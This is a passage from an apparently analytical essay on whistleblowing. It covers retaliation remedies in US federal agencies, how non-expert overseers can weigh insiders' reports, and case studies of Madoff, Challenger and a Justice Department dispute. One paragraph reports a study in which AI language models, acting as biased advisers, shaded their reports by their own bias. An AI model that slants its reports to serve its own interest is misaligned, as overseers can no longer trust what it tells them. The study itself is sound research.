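With the invented values *m* = 1, *p* = 0.3, *B* = 10, *r* = 0.6 and *C* = 8, the left side is 1 + 3 = 4 and the right side is 4.8, so the insider stays silent. Raising *p* to 0.5 lifts the left side to 6, and the insider reports. Cutting *r* to 0.4 instead lowers the right side to 3.2, and the insider also reports.

Overseers tend to concentrate on *r*, but *p* may matter more. In 2010 the MSPB asked employees what would influence a decision to report wrongdoing, and 54% said they would give at least some weight to a belief that nothing would be done, compared with 37% for fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal. The most common worry, at 74%, was whether they had enough proof. The question was hypothetical, and people may overestimate their own courage. Beri and Baker studied people who did report wrongdoing and found that at least 43% had worried about retaliation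 and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act. They lacked the information to judge many of the cases, so their data can't show which of these two fears was more common.

A remedy for retaliation reduces *C*. In the invented example, the insider would report only if remedies recovered more than a sixth of the cost on average. Suppose the insider expects a 15% chance of winning, as in Homeland Security's investigated cases, and optimistically assumes that winning would restore everything. The expected cost then falls from 4.8 to about 4.1, still slightly too high for the insider to report.

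Whistleblowers who win their retaliation claims rarely recover everything they lost. FEDweek's *Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling* reports that GAO interviewed 21 whistleblowers at the Department of Veterans Affairs who had settled their claims. They described legal costs, poor health, forced moves and further retaliation during the settlement talks, and one now wanted only "to be left alone to rot in the corner".

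Delay also adds to the burden on whistleblowers. At Homeland Security, 39 of the 73 investigations took more than three years. The law then gives the department's secretary 30 days to decide whether to provide a remedy, and GAO found that the secretary missed this deadline in all 11 cases of confirmed retaliation. By May 2026 the secretary had agreed to act in five cases, and six were still awaiting a decision. Nobody in the department was responsible for making sure the decisions were on time.

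### The Office of Special Counsel and the Board

Most civilian federal employees can take a complaint of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, which is unrelated to the special prosecutors who investigate presidents. The office investigates and can press the agency to reverse the punishment. If the agency refuses, the office can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order the agency to reinstate the employee with back pay. The office can also seek discipline for the manager who retaliated. If the office doesn't help, the employee can go to the Board directly once the office closes the complaint or 120 days pass. An administrative judge hears the case first, and either side can then ask the Board's three members to review the decision.

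Federal News Network's *Office of Special Counsel has ‘growing staffing concerns’ amid record caseload* (2025) reports that the office received 6,251 new cases in fiscal 2024 and obtained 450 "favorable outcomes" for employees, both records. The ratio of these numbers is not a success rate for retaliation claims, because the new cases included 1,757 disclosures of wrongdoing as well as complaints about other matters, and many of the outcomes probably came from cases that employees had filed in earlier years.

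President Trump dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, although the law lets a president remove the special counsel only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A district judge reinstated Dellinger while he sued and then ruled the dismissal unlawful, but on 5 March an appeals court let Trump remove him while the case continued, according to WBHM's *Trump administration can remove head of federal watchdog agency, appeals court rules*. Dellinger dropped the case the next day. Also on 5 March, the Board ruled at his office's request that more than 5,000 dismissed employees should return to work at the Department of Agriculture, so the two bodies could evidently still help many employees when they worked together.

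Accounts of the office since then conflict. ABNewswire's *Federal Whistleblower Oversight Has Functionally Collapsed* (2026), a press release featuring an employment lawyer, reports 397 favourable outcomes in fiscal 2025, while complaints rose by 64%. If those figures are right, outcomes per complaint fell by almost half, though some of the new complaints may succeed later. Charles Baldis, the office's chief counsel, claims in *OSC delivered record results for federal employees in fiscal 2026* that the office achieved some of the strongest results in its history despite a 43-day furlough. He has as obvious an interest as the lawyer does.

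The office has at least continued to contradict agencies. In May 2026 Baldis told the president that the Federal Aviation Administration had unreasonably concluded that its slow reviews of pilots' medical certificates posed no safety risk. AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes* reports that the agency had increased its medical officers from 52 to 78 after a medical officer raised the problem.

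The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) needs at least two members to decide appeals. It had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and MSPB's *The Perceived Incidence of Prohibited Personnel Practices*, published in 2019, notes that the Board then had no members. Administrative judges continued to hear cases, but an agency that lost could petition the Board for review, and the case then waited in a backlog that grew to about 3,800. An employee who had won might return to the payroll in the meantime but could not get a final decision.

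The Board lost its quorum again in 2025. Trump dismissed one of its members, Cathy Harris, in February, and an appeals court allowed her removal in March, according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court rules Trump can fire board members of independent agencies*. The Board regained its quorum that October, without Harris. The Supreme Court refused to hear her case on 30 June 2026, the day after it decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. Kohn, in *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders*, argues that *Slaughter* endangers the Board's work because its members must be able to rule against the administration without fearing for their jobs. Members can still rule against it, but an employee's protection now depends on their willingness to risk being fired as well as on the law.

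### Fewer employees with a way to appeal

The Board has also narrowed the protection it offers. The Justice Department dismissed two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, without the usual procedures in February 2025. An administrative judge ordered their reinstatement, but the Board held that they exercised enough executive authority for the Constitution to override their civil service protections, according to JURIST's *Fired US immigration judges appeal to federal court following administrative board denial*. Wagner (2026) reports in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* that the full federal appeals court that reviews the Board's decisions agreed in June 2026 to hear a challenge to such dismissals, a step it rarely takes. Neither judge was a known whistleblower, but if the Board's reasoning survives, an official in a similar post who reports wrongdoing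 might have no enforceable protection against dismissal.

A larger change affects about 50,000 employees in jobs that the administration regards as influencing policy. Under a rule effective 9 March 2026, agencies can dismiss them at will. According to National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), a critical article by employment lawyers, these employees can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Board or file a retaliation complaint with the Office of Special Counsel. Retaliation is still forbidden, but their own agency decides whether it happened, usually through its head or top lawyer. People in policy jobs are especially likely to see misconduct by senior officials, so the rule removes outside protection where the expertise gap is often widest.

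The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce for the president, proposed taking over appeals filed by probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Moves to Replace MSPB in Probationary Worker Termination Appeals*, the office cited the Board's missing quorum as a reason. The missing quorum was a real problem, but the president had helped cause it by dismissing Harris. The proposal would remove the right to a hearing, and most cases would be decided on written records that the agency largely controls.

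The State Department has its own appeals board. In 2026, the administration limited the board's power to challenge dismissals, asserting that the secretary of state has the final say (Heckman, 2026, *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members*).

Secrecy agreements may discourage reports before any retaliation occurs. Wagner (2026) reports in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that in September 2026 the administration was considering using these agreements much more widely, and Democrats from Virginia introduced a bill to let whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplines them for breaking one. Agencies must already tell employees who sign these agreements about their right to report wrongdoing, but MSPB found that the share who remembered being told fell between 2016 and 2021.

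### Does protection shelter bad employees?

Some managers would welcome weaker whistleblower protection for honest reasons. A supervisor with a careless auditor who once reported a minor breach of the rules might decide that defending a dismissal against a claim of retaliation isn't worth the trouble. The supervisor might instead give the auditor's work to more reliable colleagues, who would soon notice that carelessness goes unpunished.

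The political scientist Michael Ting examined a version of this problem in a 2008 mathematical model. In the model, an employee's effort determines the quality of a project. A manager then decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline the employee. The employee and a politician both want only good projects to go ahead. The employee can blow the whistle to reveal the project's quality to the politician, who can overrule the manager.

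The value of protection in the model depends on what the manager wants. If the manager tends to approve projects, protection may reduce the employee's effort so much that the politician would do better to ban whistleblowing. One plausible reason is that an unprotected employee who knows the manager will approve almost anything has to make the project good in the first place, whereas a protected employee can work less and report the project if it turns out badly. A manager who tends to reject projects may try to suppress the employee's effort. In that case, protection prevents the suppression and always benefits the politician.

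Friebel and Guriev, in *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms*, find another drawback. In their model, the head of a company plans to exaggerate its earnings, and a division manager may have evidence of the plan. The manager is more likely to have it when their own division is doing badly. Because the head may pay for the manager's silence, poor results can bring a reward, which gives the manager less reason to work hard.

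In Ting's model, protection is always good under a reluctant manager, but it can do harm under one who wants to approve an aircraft or release a product despite its faults. Overseers usually worry about the second kind of manager, so pointing to the first is not a very reassuring reply to Ting. A better reply is that protection does harm in the model only when the loss from reduced effort exceeds the value of the information. That could easily be true of a small grants programme, but a single disclosure that prevents a plane crash would outweigh a great deal of lost effort.

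The law still lets managers discipline a whistleblower for bad work, and a supervisor who records every employee's mistakes as they happen has much less to fear from a complaint. Managers have a more legitimate grievance about slow investigations, since a wrongly accused manager may also wait three years for an answer.

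## How a recipient without expertise can judge a report

An insider who gets past the threat of retaliation still has to convince somebody, which is the fourth of the five premises. An overseer that needs an informant because it doesn't understand the work also lacks the knowledge to check what the informant says. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether one person can tell a real doctor from a fake one. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues instead that a novice who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have good reasons of another kind for believing the expert.

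### Claims an outsider can check

Goldman calls a statement "exoteric" if a novice can establish its truth and "esoteric" if not. A whistleblower's report often contains both kinds. Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that a company's valve design is unsafe, that a manager forged the date on the test certificate, and that the company never ran the high-pressure test. Only another engineer could assess the design, but a clerk with access to the files could check the date and the missing test in an afternoon. Without the report, the clerk would have had no reason to pick out that certificate from thousands of others. The engineer's trustworthiness hardly matters for the two claims the clerk can check.

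The forged date also gives the regulator a reason to distrust the company's assurances about the design. It doesn't prove that the valve is dangerous, because the manager may have forged the certificate of a sound valve to meet a deadline.

Allegations about a veterans' hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, included both kinds of claim. The inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found that many patients had waited months for appointments, partly because staff had manipulated the scheduling to make the hospital appear to meet its targets, according to AHRQ's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014). Auditors can establish that from appointment records. A whistleblower also alleged in February 2014 that 40 veterans had died while waiting. The inspector general's office received no list of names, so it reviewed 3,409 patients identified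 from waiting lists, its hotline, Congress and the press. It described 45 cases with serious lapses in care but could not assert that delays in care had caused the deaths. Records can show that a patient died while on a waiting list, but deciding whether an earlier appointment would have saved the patient takes medical judgement, and sometimes even doctors can't tell.

A lay reader can easily misunderstand such a finding. Good, Marshall and Dooley wrote in *Delays Didn't Necessarily Cause Veteran Deaths, VA Report Finds* (2014) that the waits and cover-ups "didn't cause any deaths", although the VA inspector general had said only that his office couldn't show that they did. The office also told the Senate that it had not applied Arizona's test for medical negligence and had no authority to decide whether the department had been negligent.

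Some claims that only an expert can assess now can be checked by anyone later. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a certain day in 2130. Assessing it today takes astronomical knowledge, but on the day anyone in the city can look up. A recipient can ask an informant for small predictions that will soon come true or fail. The engineer who says the valve is unsafe might predict that the seals on the oldest units have already cracked. A clerk can recognise a cracked seal, so the recipient can check this prediction without waiting for the valve to burst.

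### How far one report should change the recipient's mind

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. In an example with invented numbers, like those below, 50 of 1,000 offices (5%) are hiding a serious wrong. An insider makes a report in 40% of the guilty offices and, through error or malice, in 4% of the innocent ones, so a report is ten times as likely in a guilty office. The recipient gets 20 true reports and 38 false ones, so the chance that any one report is true is 20 in 58, or about 34%.

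Odds make the calculation quicker. The initial odds of wrongdoing are 1 to 19. One report multiplies them by 10, giving 10 to 19, which is the same 34%. A second, independent report of the same strength multiplies them by 10 again, giving 100 to 19, or about 84%.

A recipient may therefore be right both to think that a single report is probably false and to investigate it, because the report raises the probability of wrongdoing almost sevenfold and checking a date takes little effort. Silence is only weak evidence of innocence. Of the 942 offices that produce no report, 30 are guilty, so silence lowers the probability of wrongdoing only from 5% to about 3%. If every insider is too frightened to speak, it doesn't lower the probability at all.

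The rise from 34% to 84% depends on the word "independent". Two engineers who read the same mistaken memo are likely to make the same mistake. Goldman works out what a second voice adds. Call the informants X and Y. After X has reported, Y's report multiplies the odds by

P(Y reports, given that X has and there is wrongdoing) ÷ P(Y reports, given that X has and there is no wrongdoing)

If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay the same and the recipient should remain at 34%. The same is true if Y repeats X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. But if Y thinks about X's claim and backs it 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the odds double to 20 to 19, and the probability rises to about 51%.

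A recipient with several reports should find out how each informant learned of the problem. A second informant adds something by seeing the problem separately, or by hearing the first informant's reasons and looking hard for a flaw in them. Goldman calls uncritical followers "clones" of their leader, a term that would be almost literal for officials copied from one person.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that voices can sometimes add weight even when they aren't independent, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower does seem to add weight in at least one sort of case. An experienced engineer may repeat a colleague's warning without checking it because he has been right for years, and her support is then evidence that he is reliable. Goldman's formula can accommodate this, since she would be less likely to follow a colleague who was often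 wrong, but the example shows that hearing the warning only from him isn't always a good reason to ignore her.

Informants can also influence one another without sharing a source. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) study people who may accuse the same superior and can't prove their claims. When a conviction brings a very heavy punishment, each accuser has a strong reason to speak if the others are going to. Their reports then reflect guesses about one another as well as what the superior did, and can become almost uninformative. Pei and Strulovici suggest a lighter punishment as one remedy, which might make accusations more believable but would be hard to defend to a victim.

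### Informants who want something

An informant who knows the truth may still shade it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard account of how much a listener can believe. In its model, an expert advises a decision maker but would prefer a somewhat different decision. The paper shows that the expert in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the message is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such outcomes exist, but confirmed the theorem.

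Suppose an engineer knows how dangerous a product is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator, who considers every point on the scale equally likely, must choose how strictly to control the product. The regulator wants the strictness to equal the danger, while the engineer wants it to exceed the danger by a bias *b*, which both know. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness chosen and the strictness he or she wants. The engineer can say anything without penalty, and the regulator can't check it.

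If *b* is 0.1 and the regulator believes any number the engineer gives, an engineer who knows the danger is 0.5 will say 0.6. A regulator who expects this will subtract 0.1, so the engineer will say 0.7, and so on. The regulator can't trust any exact figure, but can believe a rougher message.

Let the engineer say only "low" or "high", with the boundary at *t*. On hearing "low", the regulator's best choice is the middle of the lower range, *t*/2. On hearing "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. An engineer who sees a danger of exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two words, or the boundary would shift. The strictness that this engineer wants, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's two choices:

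*t* + *b* = (1 + 2*t*)/4, so *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. "Low" means a danger between 0 and 0.3, and the regulator responds by setting the strictness at 0.15. "High" means a danger between 0.3 and 1, and the regulator sets it at 0.65. When the bias reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to 0, so the engineer would say "high" whatever the danger and the regulator would learn nothing. In general, the expert can send *j* distinguishable messages only if the bias is below 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)) (Jain and Roy, 2026, *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*). This limit is 1/4 for two messages and 1/12 for three, so a bias of 0.1 allows at most two.

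At this bias, using two messages instead of none cuts the regulator's average squared error by 63%, from about 0.083 to 0.031. "High" covers 70% of the scale and "low" only 30%, so the regulator learns more when a cautious engineer says that a product is fairly safe than when the engineer says it is dangerous. With a sales manager, whose bias runs the other way, the regulator learns more from an admission that the product is dangerous.

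The gap between the two sides' interests can change with circumstances. Jain and Roy apply their model to a treasury that relies on a spending agency to know how well a programme would work locally. The agency wants a bigger budget than the treasury does, especially when the economic outlook is good, so an optimistic official forecast makes the agency's account of local conditions less believable. In their example, a fully informative forecast would let the expert make five distinctions after bad news and none after good news. A vaguer forecast would allow four after one report and two after the other, and would serve the decision maker better overall.

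People often seem to reveal more than this theory predicts, according to laboratory experiments cited in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). The paper also tested eight AI language models in the expert's role, and they mostly stated the true value plus their own bias. On a scale where 1 is full disclosure, the models averaged about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, excluding one that often ignored the required format. The most informative outcome in the theory scores 0.18. Anyone who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true value, but an overseer dealing with an angry or ambitious employee rarely knows how large the bias is.

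### When acting on a report exposes the informant

Acting on a believable report can cause harm. Suppose the manager of a care home is taking bribes, and only the bookkeeper knows. If inspectors come after every report and at no other time, the manager will know from a visit that the bookkeeper talked. The manager can therefore threaten to ruin the bookkeeper if inspectors appear. If the threat works, the bookkeeper keeps quiet, the inspectors stay away, and the manager never has to carry out the threat.

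*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) presents a mathematical model of an overseer who relies on informants whom a wrongdoer can threaten. If the overseer's actions follow the reports too closely, the wrongdoer can learn whom to threaten and when. To keep informants talking, the overseer has to act sometimes without a report and sometimes ignore one.

Suppose the manager puts the chance of a report at 20%, and inspectors visit after 70% of reports but also visit 20% of the homes that nobody has reported. When they arrive, the manager's estimate rises to about 47% instead of 100%. A manager who has threatened to punish the bookkeeper after any visit must now sometimes punish one who stayed silent, or else let the threat lapse. Reporting raises the chance of a visit by 50 percentage points instead of 100, so the bookkeeper has less to gain from staying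 silent.

Inspectors also have a reason not to act on every report. If they did, the manager would know after a year without a visit that the bookkeeper had kept quiet, and could safely pay for the silence. With the invented figures, there is still about a 9% chance after a year without a visit that the bookkeeper talked.

The drawbacks of this protection are that inspectors spend time on honest homes and some true reports go without a response. Nobody should accept an unanswered report when a delay could kill a resident. Inaction may also discourage informants, many of whom already doubt that anyone will act. An overseer who deliberately doesn't act on a report should tell the informant why, if they can do so secretly.

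Inspectors general can hide that a tip prompted a visit more easily than most recipients can, because they also make routine audit visits. An overseer who acts only on tips has no routine visits to provide that cover. This favours the weaker claim that insider channels add to an overseer's own efforts but don't replace them.

### Four aids to credibility

An overseer may lack facts, the skill to interpret them, or a standard for judging them. Documents mainly supply facts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts theories in which people can say anything with theories in which they can withhold information but can't lie. A document that the recipient can authenticate moves a claim towards the second kind of situation. The informant's motives then matter less, because a forged certificate is forged whatever the informant's reasons for revealing it. The informant can still be selective,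 for example by handing over only three failed tests out of three hundred. An inspector general can demand the other 297 results, but a journalist usually can't. Documents sometimes also supply a standard, if they include a written rule that the organisation broke, but the recipient still needs the skill to interpret a test result.

Penalties for false reports make an informant's factual claims more reliable but add no new knowledge. They work only if somebody may eventually discover a lie, as in Lupia and McCubbins's model. Discovery is least likely for claims that need expert judgement, so penalties are least effective where the overseer most needs help. Still, theory suggests that even small penalties can matter a lot. *Truth and Deception* (2026) describes an outcome in which messages become fully informative when lying leaves the sender only slightly worse off.

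Penalties can also deter honest people from reporting. In the example of the 1,000 offices, suppose a penalty halves false reports, from 4% of innocent offices to 2%. If true reports stay at 40%, one report raises the probability of wrongdoing to about 51% instead of 34%. If the penalty also halves true reports, the probability stays at 34%, and the overseer learns of half as many wrongs. The safest course is to punish only people who knew their report was false.

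A rival expert can supply the skill that the recipient lacks. When two experts disagree, Goldman suggests that the novice consider how well each answers the other, which of them other experts agree with, and their credentials, interests and track records. An expert who rebuts every point and whose own points go unanswered probably knows more, although coaching can make a witness sound quick and confident. Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, since companies might fund the more promising drugs, but a novice would be unwise to ignore the difference.

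Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, though a novice often can't get them. Rival experts may also share a bias, particularly in a small field where nearly everyone has worked for the same few companies. Neither rival experts nor insiders can set the standard for the overseer.

Corroboration from someone with opposed interests mainly gives the recipient facts, along with some skill if that person is also an expert. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) considers a decision maker who can consult two perfectly informed experts, and finds that consulting the second never helps if both are biased in the same direction. The published version (2001) adds that consulting two experts with opposite biases always helps, and that letting them rebut each other may bring out the whole truth.

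This result differs from the Bayes example, in which a second report helped enormously whatever the informants wanted, because Krishna and Morgan's experts never make mistakes. A second like-minded witness can protect the recipient against error, since two people who looked separately are unlikely to have made the same mistake, but offers little protection against exaggeration, since both have the same reason to exaggerate. If a safety officer and a production manager both say that the company skipped the test, the regulator has some protection against error and exaggeration.

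But their interests must conflict over the matter in question. A union official and a factory owner may fight about pay every year and still agree to hide a defect that would close the factory.

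## Disclosures that were received and not acted on

A disclosure is neglected when it reaches someone with the power to act who doesn't properly investigate it or act on it. The recipient may dismiss it without looking into it, or believe it and still do nothing. Many insiders stay silent because they expect nothing to happen, so neglect also discourages later reports.

Recipients neglect disclosures for four main reasons. Some don't understand what the informant is telling them. Some understand but have too few staff to investigate. Some can open an inquiry or recommend a change but lack the authority to get the records or order the change. And some would rather not know, because the answer might delay a project or anger a superior.

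When a recipient doesn't act on a disclosure, lack of expertise is the cause only if the recipient didn't understand it. Suppose an overseer lends the recipient an excellent engineer for a month. The engineer would greatly help a recipient who couldn't follow the report. An understaffed recipient would benefit about as much from any other competent helper, and the engineer would make little difference to a recipient who lacked authority or didn't want to know. In practice these causes often occur together, and a recipient who doesn't want to know can always blame a shortage of staff.

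### What Harry Markopolos sent to the SEC

Bernard Madoff ran a well-known stock-trading firm in New York and a secretive investment business that was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid existing investors with money from new ones instead of from profits. After Madoff confessed in December 2008, David Kotz, the inspector general of the SEC, investigated why the regulator had missed the fraud. His office searched about 3.7 million e-mails, questioned 122 people and produced a report of more than 450 pages. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints since 1992 and could have uncovered the scheme if it had investigated any of them competently.

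Harry Markopolos, an outside expert, wrote the most detailed complaint. He worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to copy Madoff's strategy and compete for his clients. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (Markopolos, 2009), he told the House that he and three colleagues had used only public information. He suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page marketing document, and thought he had proved it within four hours. He gave the SEC versions of his analysis in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

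Madoff claimed to buy 30 to 35 large American stocks that together moved much like the S&P 100, an index of 100 large companies. He also claimed to trade put and call options on that index. A put pays its owner if the index falls below a set level, and a call pays its owner if the index rises above a set level. Madoff supposedly sold calls to other investors for immediate income.

Suppose an investor holds $100 million of stocks, buys puts that cover any fall beyond 2% in a month, and sells calls that give up any rise beyond 2%. The income from the calls pays for the puts. If the market rises 5%, the investor gains only $2 million. If it falls 5%, the investor loses $2 million instead of $5 million, so the options reduce the loss but can't turn it into a profit.

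The table sets out four of Markopolos's arguments and what a reader would need to know to follow them.

| Argument | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|
| Madoff reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 index fell in 28 | That investments in shares normally lose money in some months |
| His returns had a 6% correlation with the market, when 30% to 60% would have been plausible | What correlation measures, and how far the options should have reduced it |
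| After costs, the strategy as he described it could hardly have made money | How to price options |
| There weren't enough S&P 100 options in existence for him to be using the strategy | How many options the strategy required |

The last argument needs an expert only to calculate how many puts it would take to protect the stock. One S&P 100 option covers 100 times the value of the index. To illustrate with round numbers, if the index stands at 600, one option covers $60,000 of stock, so protecting $6 billion of stock would take 100,000 puts. A clerk can then compare the result with the number of options outstanding, which Markopolos found in the *Wall Street Journal*.

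The first argument needs almost no expertise, but it leaves more room for an innocent explanation. A 2001 magazine article remarked on Madoff's "astonishing ability" to move into cash before the market fell. Markopolos himself at first thought the returns might be real but earned illegally through front-running, which means using knowledge of brokerage customers' orders to trade ahead of them. A lay reader could tell the record was strange but would need help to work out why.

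Some SEC staff did understand Markopolos's analysis. By his account, Ed Manion, a former trader who worked in the Boston office, urged colleagues for years to act on it, while the office's head of enforcement couldn't follow any of it. In 2005 Mike Garrity, a Boston branch chief, found some of the mathematics difficult, so Markopolos spent several hours explaining it on a whiteboard until he understood. Garrity looked into the case and found irregularities. He told Markopolos that he would have sent inspectors the next day if Madoff had been based in New England, but because Madoff was in New York, he had to pass the case to the New York office.

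Markopolos says the SEC branch chief never understood the report and never asked him a question. He had reason to be angry with the SEC, but Kotz also found that the enforcement staff didn't appreciate the significance of his analysis and turned down offers of more evidence.

In *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005), a chain of e-mails, the SEC examiner Peter Lamore wrote that Markopolos wanted "to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud" and was on "a fishing expedition". It was reasonable to ask what Markopolos wanted, but Lamore drew the wrong conclusion. Markopolos had written in the same chain that the SEC paid rewards only in insider-trading cases. He might have earned one if Madoff was front-running, but he saw only a slight chance of that and argued that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which would have earned him no SEC reward.

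### What the examiners did and didn't check

The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations connected with Madoff's investment business. In 1992 it suspected one of his associates of running a Ponzi scheme and made sure the associate's customers got their money back. The staff seem not to have considered that Madoff might have taken that money from other clients.

In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, each unaware of the other, until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it was requesting. Both teams focused on front-running. When they caught him in contradictions, they either ignored them or asked him to explain and accepted implausible answers. The investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 submission mostly considered whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether investors in the hedge funds had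 received adequate disclosures.

None of these inquiries confirmed with an independent party that Madoff's trades had taken place. The Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps central records of the securities that American financial firms hold. If Madoff had bought billions of dollars of stock for his clients, his firm's account there should have shown it. In 1992 SEC staff looked at DTC records, but they got them from Madoff. ABA Journal reports that in 2006 Madoff gave the SEC his DTC account number and expected the fraud to be over by Monday. Nobody at the SEC used the number to check his trades.

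Staff came close to the truth in other ways. One examination team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then regulated brokers, for trading data. The team never sent it, claiming that the data would take too long to review. An official on the other examination requested Madoff's trading records from a financial institution he had named. The institution replied that his account had been inactive during the period in question, and the official saw no need to follow up. Enforcement staff later asked the association whether Madoff had held any options on a certain date. It said he had not, and they took no further steps.

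All four causes of neglect may have contributed. The unsent letter suggests a shortage of time or staff. One team doubted its own authority because it thought it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that supplied Madoff with money. According to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and declined his file on Madoff, which looks more like not wanting to know. Kotz found no evidence that personal ties to the Madoff family had influenced the staff or that senior officials had interfered.

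Lack of understanding still best explains what happened to the two replies. An investigator who knew that Madoff's whole strategy depended on trading stocks and options would hardly have ignored evidence that he wasn't trading them. Consultants who reviewed the examinations for Kotz reached a similar view in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). They found that both teams lacked the expertise to spot fraud, and that the examiners didn't understand how Madoff's firm would have carried out and settled its trades.

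Kotz found that many private investors noticed the same warning signs and decided not to invest, although they had no legal power to demand information. Markopolos's *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (2009), an e-mail he first sent to the SEC in 2008, repeats a second-hand story about an investor who asked Madoff for records of individual trades. The investor compared them with the public record of market prices, found that none matched, and withdrew his money. These investors knew more about trading than the SEC's examiners did, but they also had their own or their clients' money at risk, which may have made them more careful.

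The SEC's failed inquiries made matters worse because Madoff told hesitant potential investors that the SEC had examined him and found no fraud. An overseer that investigates without understanding what it sees can therefore do more harm than one that openly declines to investigate.

### Engineers who were understood and overruled

The decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 was a different kind of failure, because the people who rejected the warning largely understood it. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints were sealed with rubber O-rings. On the evening of 27 January, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA managers in a conference call that cold would stiffen the rubber and could let hot gas escape. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

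NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its objection. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Many of the managers on the call were engineers by training and could follow the argument about stiff rubber. But they doubted the evidence because the seals had also suffered damage on a warm day and Thiokol's engineers couldn't say exactly how cold was too cold. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, later compared all the earlier flights, a comparison nobody had presented during the call. The seals had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

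A statistician might have helped, but the comparison required only counting, and the managers could have asked for it. Instead they pressed the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe. The commission also found that the senior officials who made the final decision didn't know that the engineers had objected. Giving the engineers a right to take their objection directly to those officials would probably have helped more than adding another rocket expert to the call.

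### Erez Reuveni's complaint

A current dispute at the Justice Department is harder to classify because the main facts remain contested. The department fired Erez Reuveni, an immigration lawyer, in 2025 after he opposed his superiors' legal approach to deportations. In a complaint to Congress and the department's inspector general, he alleged that department leaders were deliberately misleading courts and weren't interested in obeying them. He also alleged that Emil Bove, then a senior official, had told lawyers they might need to consider ignoring court orders, and that his own firing was retaliation for whistleblowing. The department denies retaliating. Bove, now a federal appeals judge, said he had given no direction that would disqualify him from the bench.

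Polantz reports in *DOJ whistleblower complains to Congress that internal watchdog isn’t doing its job* that Reuveni's lawyers wrote to the House and Senate judiciary committees in 2026. They alleged that the inspector general had investigated none of the serious misconduct allegations made over the previous 15 months, including those from members of Congress. A department spokesman replied that Reuveni was "desperate for relevancy" and that there was no legitimate basis to investigate lawyers for vigorously representing the United States. The inspector general's office did not respond to a request for comment.

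The office had given Reuveni two reasons for not investigating. It cited pending litigation, and in January 2026 it told him that it would refer his allegations to the Office of Professional Responsibility, which handles complaints about the department's lawyers. Reuveni's lawyers respond that litigation nearly always accompanies an inspector general's investigation. They add that the deputy attorney general removed the chief of the Office of Professional Responsibility in 2025, and that it has fewer than three dozen employees, compared with more than 400 in the inspector general's office.

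Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, since an inspector general at the Justice Department can find plenty of people who know what a court order means. A limit on authority is more plausible. Reuveni's lawyers themselves recall in their letter that inspectors general used to "fight tooth and nail" for investigations that belonged to the Office of Professional Responsibility, which implies that the referral may have followed the normal rules. But an inspector general who didn't want to confront the department's leaders could use the same rules as an excuse. The referral will look reasonable if that office investigates seriously, but Reuveni's lawyers say it has shown no interest in doing so.

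### How much goes unanswered

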